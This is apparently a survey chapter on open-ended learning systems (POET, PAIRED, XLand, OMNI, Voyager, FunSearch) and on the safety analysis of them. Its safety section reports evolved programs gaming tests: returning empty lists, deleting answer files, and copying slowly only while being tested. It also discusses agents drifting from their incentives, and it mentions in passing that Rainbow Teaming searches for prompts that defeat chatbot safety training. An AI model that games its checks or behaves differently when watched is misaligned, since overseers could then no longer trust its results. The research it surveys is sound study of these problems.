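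### Enhanced POET and a count of new problems

The upper limits meant that POET would eventually run out of new environments to create. Its measure of novelty was just as restrictive, since it compared stump heights and gap widths and could not be used in a world without stumps or gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both the limits and the novelty measure, reduced the computation needed for transfers, and proposed a way to measure whether the system was still producing anything new.

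The new courses come from the kind of network that generated the pictures on Picbreeder. Here the network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Because these networks can grow without limit, they can in principle describe any landscape at any level of detail.

But two such landscapes have no list of obstacle settings to compare, so Enhanced POET compares how the walkers rank on each. It tests every current and archived network on both courses, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and turns the results into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose three walkers rank −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on flat ground. If a slightly bumpy course leaves the order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is zero, however different it looks. If a course with stumps reverses the order, because the walker that lifts one leg wastefully on flat ground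 now does best, the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. On the original obstacle courses, this general measure led to the same variety as the hand-made one but took about 82 per cent more computation.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when tested on every network the run had produced so far, and that a network later solved. This excludes trivial variations and impossible courses. The original POET's count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after the first 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

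The count depends on the walkers, many of which are specialists. A course that changes how they rank against one another may look much like an earlier course to a person. The count can therefore show that the new problems were new to the system, which most earlier measures could not, but it can't show that they were interesting.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with direct training and added PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They used a curriculum that a person might well design, which flattened the target landscape completely and then raised it to full height in 50 equal steps. Both approaches solved some of the targets from early in the runs and none from the last tenth. These targets were hard cases, because the researchers had picked the course with the lowest initial score from each stage.

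Enhanced POET's developers expect the count of terrains solved to level off once a run has found every kind that a walker with two short legs can cross. They attribute this limit to the simulated world and consider the algorithm itself unbounded, but nobody can test that claim without a world that keeps offering new challenges.

### Clune's three pillars

Jeff Clune, one of POET's inventors, thought it could help produce a general intelligence. In 2019 most researchers were improving single components of AI, such as a type of memory or a training trick, apparently assuming that somebody would one day combine them into a general intelligence. Clune (2019) calls this the manual path in *AI-GAs*. He doubted it would be the fastest, because nobody knew how many components were missing and a machine made of dozens of interacting parts would be very hard to debug. He proposed instead building an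 AI-generating algorithm, which would start from simple conditions and learn everything else, including how to learn.

The proposal has three "pillars". The first is to have algorithms search for the architecture of neural networks, meaning how their parts connect. The second is to have algorithms discover the learning rules, so that a network gets better at learning. The third is to generate the environments in which the networks learn. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied, and described POET as a first step toward it.

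Clune thinks that judging an environment generator by how intelligent its learners become would fail, even if people could agree on a definition of intelligence. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Lehman, a breeder who starts with bacteria and selects those that do best on IQ tests gets no guidance from the scores, because every bacterium scores zero. A generator can aim at a particular skill when the goal is modest, but for general intelligence Clune would rather produce an expanding set of problems and solutions, and wait for intelligence to appear as the solution to some of them.

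Clune gives two main arguments that this could work. First, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision, where researchers spent years designing edge and texture detectors before networks learned better ones from data. Second, evolution has already produced general intelligence once, with a simple algorithm and no plan. This proves that the method is possible, but it may require too much computation. Clune concedes that evolution used an unfathomable amount, and that researchers don't know which of its ingredients they could leave out. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. Language models have since taken a route that matches neither description well, since much of their ability comes from one fixed objective and a vast supply of human writing. Any comparison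 of which path is fastest therefore has to include this route, which Clune's left out.

### Regret as a measure of a useful problem

POET sorts problems using pass marks that its designers chose by hand, 50 and 300 points in the original version. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule to find the right difficulty automatically. They call the general task unsupervised environment design. The developer leaves some of an environment's settings open, such as the positions of walls in a grid, and an algorithm chooses the settings that will best help an agent learn.

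The simplest way to generate environments is to place blocks at random, but this almost never produces a maze. Another method trains a designer to build environments where the agent scores as low as possible. The designer soon learns to wall in the goal completely, so the agent always scores zero and learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues reward the designer for regret, the gap between the best return an agent could have achieved in an environment and the return it actually got. (The return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less.) Nobody knows the best achievable return in a new maze, so their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The agent they want to train is the protagonist, and the second one is the antagonist:

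regret = return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist

The method estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several attempts. A third network, the designer, places the walls, the start and the goal. Training rewards the designer and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal, minus a little for every step it takes, and the designer is considering four mazes:

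| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long winding corridors | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded when the protagonist fails has no reason to prefer one of the last three mazes over another. If it is rewarded for regret instead, it gets nothing for the walled-in goal, because the antagonist fails there too, and nothing for the empty room. It gets the most for the single wall, which is the easiest maze the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to walk around the wall, the regret there drops to about 0.1 or less and the winding corridors become the better choice, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting a threshold.

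The mazes in the experiments grew more complex in this way. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists in human-designed layouts that no agent had seen, with 50 attempts per method. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, against 10 per cent for agents whose designer was trained to make them fail and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the others never did. Much of POET was specific to the two-legged walker, so Dennis and colleagues instead tested the nearest equivalent, a population of designers and agents. In training, it did about as well as random layouts.

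Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible if training reaches a stable point where neither the designer nor either agent can improve its own result, and the designer and antagonist are making the best joint response to the protagonist. They note that training of this kind need not reach such a point. The measured regret is also zero both for impossible mazes and for solvable mazes that the antagonist hasn't learned to solve, so PAIRED gives the designer no incentive to build either kind.

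POET produces a collection of specialists, each good at its own course, while PAIRED trains one agent to handle many different environments. The largest later experiments aimed for a single capable agent.

### XLand: one agent, many games

DeepMind's AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train separately for each game (DeepMind, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, 2021). In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues tried to train an agent that could play new games without separate training for each one. They built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment that can generate its own games.

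A task in XLand consists of a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps that contains coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal made up of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or seeing the opponent. A player earns a point for each moment its goal is true. If one player's goal is to see the other and the other's is to stay out of sight, the game is hide and seek. Each player sees the world from its own viewpoint and knows only its own goal.

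A beginner would learn nothing from most random tasks, so the system chose tasks based on the agent's performance. Over time the agent faced stronger opponents and more competitive games. Training ran for five generations, and the best agent from each became a teacher for the next and an extra player to train against.

The final agent earned some reward in every test task except those no human could have solved, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. It also played reasonable versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in its training. Earning some reward is weak evidence of skill, since one lucky moment is enough. Stooke and colleagues could show only that the agent achieved at least 65 per cent of the best possible result on a set of tasks they had designed by hand. The improvement between generations is easier to see in one of those tasks,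 which rewarded the agent for keeping a ball off the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked up the ball and dropped it, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall.

When Stooke and colleagues removed task adjustment from an already simplified version of their method, the score on the harder part of the test set fell by about 65 per cent.

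### AdA and the plateau after a month

The XLand agent had to manage each new task with what it already knew. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes its successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which could also learn while playing. The team added rules to XLand that make objects react with each other. For instance, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so a player has to experiment to discover them, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

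AdA got several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It kept its memory when the world was reset between tries, and reinforcement learning across a huge number of tasks rewarded it for using that memory well. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so any improvement from one try to the next came from remembering earlier tries.

There were more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The team drew a pool of 25 billion from them by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Their best method for choosing training tasks from the pool estimated AdA's regret on each task it sampled and kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. When AdA mastered a task, its regret on that task fell and another task replaced it in the archive. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random. Agents trained on the 25 billion tasks also did better on unseen tasks than agents of the same size trained on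 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks.

Extra tries improved AdA's score on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players on them. Both improved with each try, AdA at least as quickly, though some players complained of delays in the game that may have lowered their scores. AdA typically tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then repeated it by a shorter route. It failed at a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. The results show that AdA adapted quickly to new arrangements of familiar material, but not that it could adapt to any new task.

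AdA's progress also slowed. According to Hughes and colleagues, an observer would have kept seeing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. They attribute this to a task space that wasn't rich enough and a network that wasn't large enough. They therefore classify AdA as open-ended only over a limited period.

This result is surprising for a system with 25 billion tasks, and it suggests that the number of variants is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. All the tasks combine the same few shapes, colours, relations and types of rule. The original POET levelled off for a similar reason when it had used up its stumps and gaps. AdA chose its problems from a pool that people had generated beforehand, whereas POET made new ones from those it had already solved.

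### Generated worlds

A neural network can generate a whole world instead of assembling one from a limited set of parts. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 as a source of "unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents". Genie 2 is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. A user supplies one picture, and the model turns it into a three-dimensional world that a person or an AI agent can explore with keyboard and mouse controls. Programmers had to write the physics in XLand, but one of Genie's researchers explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the model produces reflections, spilled water and a rolling ball without a game engine. Genie 2's successor, Genie 3, can also start from a written description.

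Google DeepMind (2025) connected these worlds to SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the images on the screen. SIMA 2 builds on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and can plan its own steps towards a general goal, whereas its predecessor needed step-by-step instructions. It first learns from recordings of people playing. It can then practise in games it has never seen, without further human data, while Gemini supplies tasks and judges the attempts. The record of this practice helps train the next version. Google DeepMind says the agent also improved this way in worlds made by Genie.

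Combining Genie's worlds with Gemini's tasks removes the fixed set of components that limited POET and AdA, but new worlds do not necessarily provide useful new problems. A new landscape adds little if the agent's task is again to walk to a red object. The problems now depend on what Gemini proposes and can judge correctly, and the worlds depend on what Genie learned from its training data. Tracking a count like Enhanced POET's for months would show whether such a system keeps finding problems that are new to it or levels off as AdA did.

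SIMA 2 still struggles with tasks that need long-term planning or many steps, and it remembers only a short stretch of what has happened, The Decoder reports. Julian Togelius, who researches games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about using SIMA 2 for robots but noted that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

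Google has since announced that Genie can build worlds from real places in Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Genie's researchers told heise online that they mainly have robotics and disaster simulation in mind (*Like 2021 with LLMs*). In Clune's terms, these uses are closer to training for a chosen skill than to waiting for something unplanned to appear, although the same worlds could serve either purpose.

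## The first safety analysis, 2018 to 2020

Researchers who evolve programs had long known that they often get results they didn't intend, but they mostly shared examples in conversation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such results, chosen from 90 submissions.

### Passing the test without doing the task

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a falling tower moves fast. Some also somersaulted to keep moving. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature topple before the measurement began.

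GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores candidates by the number of tests they pass. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. One candidate always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

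In a third, more troubling case, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but speeds kept rising. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

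None of these programs understood what a test was. Ofria's filter removed the programs that copied themselves quickly during the test, so the only fast copiers left were those that didn't copy quickly while being tested.

Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits", so it can't show how often such failures happen. Most of them come from ordinary evolutionary algorithms with a fixed score, and the experimenters could repair the score once they saw how it was being exploited. Ofria's programs are closer to an open-ended system, because they competed to copy themselves with no target while he tried to control the result from outside.

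### Clune's warning about his own proposal

When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, he also argued that they would be more dangerous than building AI by hand. Such an algorithm is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in an intelligence superior to ours. He thought progress might come in a jump, because a given amount of computing power could achieve little until someone added the last missing ingredient, and that person might not know it was the last until afterwards. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first.

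Clune also worried that a simulated world modelled on nature's competition might produce AI inclined to violence, jealousy and deception, because these traits help agents survive. Some organisations would have a reason to use such competition if it were the fastest route to general AI, or if people believed it was. The resulting AI would probably also be a large black box, although Clune conceded that this might make no difference because ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, so he asked whether it would be ethical to repeat the process with simulated agents that might be able to feel.

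He published anyway, because he expected people to pursue the fastest path to AI whatever he did, and thought they should know the risks. He acknowledged that intelligent people disagreed with this decision. They had a point, since the same essay called for much more investment in this path, which could help bring about the pursuit he considered inevitable.

### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and colleagues analyzed these concerns more fully in 2020. They distinguish three levels at which a system can have something like a goal. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. Agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn. Their main example is human evolution, which they treat as if somebody had run it to produce a beneficial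 general intelligence.

| Level | Training a digit reader | Human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | A program that reads digits correctly | Beneficial general intelligence (assumed for the comparison) |
| Explicit incentives | Reduce the loss | Survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | None | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

The first gap is between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. AI safety researchers call this a specification problem, and Sims's towers are an example. The gap is small for the digit reader, because a lower loss is nearly the same thing as better reading. It is very large in human evolution, because an animal can survive and reproduce without benefiting anyone else.

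The second gap is between the explicit incentives and the agents' own incentives. When food was scarce, hunger served evolution's incentive well by leading our ancestors to eat enough to survive. In rich countries today, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. This is a robustness problem, because the drive has stayed the same while the surroundings have changed. There is also an assurance problem, which is to find out what an evolved agent is pursuing and whether it would accept being turned off.

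The first gap is harder to close in an open-ended search because the designer works indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will eventually lead to the result the designer wants. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, or to an organisation that decides who gets research money. Sims could see how the towers reached their speed and change the scoring. It is much harder to say what change to "survive and reproduce" would have made humans kinder, or what else that change would have altered over the following billion years.

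Tighter control also has a drawback, which Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate by imagining two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, which may include better ways to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may share, and they make less progress. Nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

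### Agents that outgrow their incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the second gap, which AI safety researchers usually treat as a failure, may sometimes be desirable. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to question their own desires and to build institutions with other aims. If humanity had devoted itself entirely to reproduction, it would have discarded justice, art and much of love as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life exists because people came to pursue more than reproduction.

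But the new values might not be good. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that there is fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips even though it can understand how trivial this is. If the thesis is right, an agent that drops its original incentive could adopt a goal that is just as trivial, or worse.

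Their own example also supports the reply. Addiction and justice both depend on human drives having diverged from reproduction, and the judgment that this divergence turned out well is made by humans. Someone who builds an open-ended system would be in evolution's position rather than ours, and from that position people who use birth control look like agents that have escaped control.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, is correct, agents that reason well may be more likely to reach the same moral judgments as people. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and an agent could know what is right without caring about it, just as the paperclip machine knows its goal is trivial but still pursues it.

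Their point still holds in a weaker form. An agent that faithfully follows an explicit incentive as crude as survival isn't safe either, so faithfulness to the incentive is a poor test of safety in these systems. This gives designers a reason to study where good values come from, but no method for producing them.

### Foxes, cane toads and killer bees

Ecoffet and colleagues also looked for evidence that people can steer the results of an open-ended process. Breeding is encouraging, since people turned wolves into dogs and one experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the record of interventions in ecosystems is discouraging. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". People released cane toads in Australia to deal with another problem, but the toads had no effect on it and did great ecological damage.

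These cases are compatible because the fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in each generation, while nobody controlled reproduction among the toads and the bees. The breeders were also changing animals that evolution had already produced, which is easier than steering evolution itself. The fox case suggests that people can correct the products of an open-ended search as long as they control what gets copied. But Ofria did control that, and his selection still failed to remove the programs he wanted to exclude, because they behaved differently in his test. Selecting for tameness likewise works only if an animal that seems tame to the breeder is also tame elsewhere.

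### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues made few confident recommendations. They mainly proposed experiments on systems too weak to do harm, and researchers have since carried out some of these, often for other reasons. (*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) later set out risks specific to such systems.)

In one proposed experiment, researchers would run a search for a while, copy its state and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up in similar places, the outcome was largely settled when they split, but if they end up far apart, it depended on later chance events. Biologists had already done this with bacteria by freezing samples and later reviving them.

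In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved programs to sort numbers into small, large and neither. Only 3 of 1,000 runs found a perfect solution. For each of those three, they started 100 new copies from every generation up to the one in which the solution appeared. In one run, the share of copies that succeeded jumped from 1 to 40 per cent at generation 39, while the best program's score stayed at 75 per cent. By generation 57 success was practically certain, although the solution didn't appear until generation 75.

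Anyone monitoring a search by its scores could therefore miss a large change in the chance of a particular outcome, because the best score can stay the same. Forking would reveal the change, but too late to help. As Ferguson and Lalejini point out, the replays take longer than letting the original run finish, and they reveal little about an outcome that nobody has yet seen. Their search also had a fixed goal, and they wanted to understand how evolution succeeds, not how to make it safe.

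Results can also be more predictable at one level than at another. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Across 96 runs that began with different programs, the winners became more alike in how they performed against human-written opponents, but their code stayed as varied as before. This modestly supports Ecoffet and colleagues' hope that open-ended searches have some high-level regularities that people can exploit, though the effect was weak and visible only across many runs.

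Forking is less convenient when language models make the changes. Ferguson and Lalejini saved storage by first running everything without detailed records, then repeating the interesting runs exactly from the same random seed. *AgentGA* (2026) and *Habitats* (2026), two systems that evolve code with language models, can't guarantee exact repeats. Researchers could still fork these systems, but only from states saved during the original run. *AgentGA* describes how two chains of work that start alike can drift apart after a small early difference, but illustrates this with a diagram and doesn't measure it. Some researchers want more divergence, and *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) searches for rules that produce it in artificial worlds.

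### Finding good things without trying bad ones

Another proposal, selective discovery, is to study whether a search can find what people want without ever evaluating something catastrophic. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing this with MAP-Elites on a grid of image categories, some marked as wanted and others as unwanted. For example, the search might have to produce a convincing image of a folding chair without ever producing a convincing image of a prison cell. This is difficult because the prison cell may be the best stepping stone to the chair.

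Nobody seems to have published this benchmark, but roboticists have tried something similar. In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) gave a safe version of MAP-Elites a model that predicts what each plan will do. The search tries plans in the model first and breeds only from those with no predicted danger. In one test, a simulated double pendulum earned more reward the higher its tip swung, but heights above a limit were unsafe. With this method, the pendulum spent 1.1 per cent of its time in the unsafe zone, against 25.6 per cent with ordinary MAP-Elites, and earned about a fifth less reward. On a simpler pendulum the figures were 0.63 and 3.01 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) applies a similar rule to a walking robot, which may try only behaviours that its model predicts will keep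 it out of marked danger zones.

These methods prevent some accidents but not all, and Paolo and colleagues warn that a wrong model could easily lead the system into danger. The methods also need someone to mark the danger in advance. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) had already suggested that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed extending that oversight with models trained to predict human preferences. *OMNI* (2023), a system in which a language model picks interesting tasks, suggested using human or AI feedback in a similar way, but left open how well it would work.

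### From one simulator to another

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term accidents to come from agents that work in simulation but fail in reality. Testing for this on real robots is slow and expensive, so they proposed training POET's walkers in the usual simulator and then testing them in a second one with different physical constants or more realistic physics. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on POET's walkers either.

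In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a four-legged robot on simulated hills and steps, then tested it on real robots. During training, an algorithm kept the terrain at medium difficulty as the controller improved. All the simulated ground was rigid, yet the real robots walked through mud, snow and running water. They completed four missions of an hour each in an underground robotics competition without a fall. A robot carrying a 10-kilogram load, which the simulation had never included, could still climb steps up to 13.4 centimetres high.

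Training on automatically adjusted terrain can therefore transfer well to the real world. But Lee and colleagues chose the types of terrain and rewarded one skill, walking as commanded, so they knew what to check when the robots went outdoors. An open-ended search may produce a skill that nobody planned, and testers would have to identify it before they could tell whether it had transferred safely.

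## Language models as inventors and judges, 2022 to 2026

Safety testers find it hard to notice unplanned skills, and the search programs were also poor at detecting them. By 2020 these programs could produce new mazes, terrains and pictures indefinitely, but they couldn't identify the ones people would care about. Formulas for novelty didn't solve this. Novelty search, for example, rewarded robots for driving ever further into the empty space outside a maze. *OMNI* describes a similar problem for an agent that practises whatever it is currently getting better at. The agent could keep learning slightly different silverware arrangements for ever, because each one is new and learnable.

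People often write about what they find useful, surprising or dull, so a language model trained on their writing can imitate those judgments. A model trained on code can also suggest changes that a programmer might make. From 2022 onwards, researchers used language models for both purposes.

### Edits in place of random mutations

A small random change to a neural network's weights usually alters its behaviour slightly, but a random change to a line of code often breaks the program. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) therefore used a language model to change the code. The model had learned from edits on GitHub and the short messages programmers wrote to explain them. Given a program and a message describing an edit, such as a small change to one function, it could write an edit to match.

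"Evolution through Large Models" (2022) first tested its language model on a short program that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by two. The program contained up to five planted bugs, four wrong variable names and a wrong divisor. The chance that one random mutation would fix every bug fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five, none of 100,000 attempts succeeded. The language model could still fix all five in a single edit.

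The main experiment evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots made of point masses and oscillating springs. The researchers used MAP-Elites with a grid of 1,728 cells, which sorted robots into twelve bands each for height, width and mass. Each run began with a simple handwritten program whose robot could barely move. The language model then edited the programs, replacing the random mutation that MAP-Elites normally uses. Each new robot's score was the distance it travelled on flat ground. Each run tried about a million edits, and most of the starting programs led to a nearly full grid.

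Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on the edits that had earned a robot a place in the grid. More of its edits then worked, and the robots improved. They also used the evolved programs to train a second model, which learned to design a suitable robot for each of a few terrains, though this training was sometimes unstable. The search had created training data where none existed, since the language model had never seen such robots.

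*Language Model Crossover* (2023) evolved the same kind of robot without a special model, by showing ordinary code models a few existing programs and having them write another. About 30 per cent of the programs written by the six-billion-parameter model produced valid robots. Rainbow Teaming later combined a similar grid with language models to find varied prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training.

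In all this work on robots, the language model produced the variations, but people chose distance, height, width and mass as the criteria for judging them.

### Choosing what to learn next

*OMNI* gave part of that judgment to a language model, which its developers call a model of interestingness. The system first estimates which tasks are at the right level of difficulty. For each task it keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. Apart from some corrections, its measure of learning progress is the gap between them:

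progress = |fast average − slow average|

A mastered task might have both averages at 0.95 and an impossible one might have both at 0, so neither shows progress. A task with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 shows progress of 0.2, so the agent practises it more often. The language model then reads a list of what the agent can already do and labels other tasks interesting or boring. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If "collect wood" and "collect 7 wood" show equal progress but the model labels only the second boring, the agent practises the first a thousand times as often.

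The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. The researchers treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeated the same tasks with different quantities, and 1,023 that always ended in failure. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20 per cent, or 60 per cent in the kitchen test.

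| Measure | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
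| Simulated kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is good evidence that the language model's labels helped, since the two versions that used learning progress differed only in those labels. But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and a task like "collect 7 wood" is easy to recognise as boring. The agent did almost as well with GPT-3's labels as with labels from an ideal judge that the researchers had built, which suggests that GPT-3 could recognise plain repetition. The advantage also held when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 invented the tasks, while the comparison system drew random ones that were mostly too hard. The difference may therefore reflect GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks as much as its ability to propose interesting ones.

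In all three tests the world itself stayed the same. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too, as program code for a physics simulator. One cycle works like this:

1. The system picks a task at random from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that the agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task in plain words.
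3. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and the end of an attempt, along with a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct it.
4. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the system discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one.
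6. If the agent passes the success check, the task enters the archive. Otherwise the model revises the environment a few times before the system files the task as a failure.

In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later tasks with platforms involved no pushing. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6.

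Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no judgments of interest. The full system produced more varied tasks. They measured variety by converting each task's text and code into numbers and counting how many regions of the resulting map the tasks occupied. They also extended Enhanced POET's count of new problems by counting only those that a language model also found interesting. This count rose throughout all the runs, which they call a new high point for the field. But the runs were short, and the count favours the full system because it partly relies on the same kind of judge that chose the tasks. The measure of variety is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what is interesting.

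### Voyager in Minecraft

In 2023, a Minecraft-playing agent called Voyager gave many people their first view of a language model choosing its own tasks over a long period. Minecraft has no fixed ending, and players explore, gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built the agent around GPT-4 without changing the model's weights.

Voyager first prompted GPT-4 to propose a task, with instructions to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard. The prompt described the character's surroundings and possessions and listed past successes and failures. GPT-4 then wrote a short program to carry out the task. After each attempt, it revised the program using any error messages and reports from the game, such as how many iron ingots were missing. A second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was done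 and suggested corrections. If the check passed, Voyager saved the program in a skill library, from which it could retrieve the five most relevant skills for later tasks. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moved on to another task.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the systems it was compared with. It took 21 rounds on average to make its first iron tool, while AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones, took 135. Voyager was also the only system to make a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs, and never without the skill library.

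The researchers then gave the agents four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. Voyager completed each one in all three attempts. Without its library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed more rounds, so the library mostly saved time. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and completed 4 of 12 when it could use Voyager's library.

Three runs per system is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt the rival systems to the game because they had been designed for text tasks. Voyager also acted through ready-made commands and never had to interpret the screen. Its archive of reusable programs is still relevant, but its scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026.

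### Searches with an exact scorer

A language model's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which avoids this problem by running every proposal through an automatic evaluator.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game SET, each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that, in each feature, are either all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio. With four features, the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the maximum size for up to six features, but only upper and lower bounds for seven or more.

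FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set. It keeps an archive of programs and their scores, shows a language model some of the best, and asks for a new one that improves on them. As *Materials science in the era of large language models* explains, a small external program then checks that the cap set is valid and counts its members. Only programs that pass the check join the archive, where they can serve as examples later. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 members, compared with the previous record of 496. It also found better rules for packing items into as few containers as possible when the items arrive one at a time.

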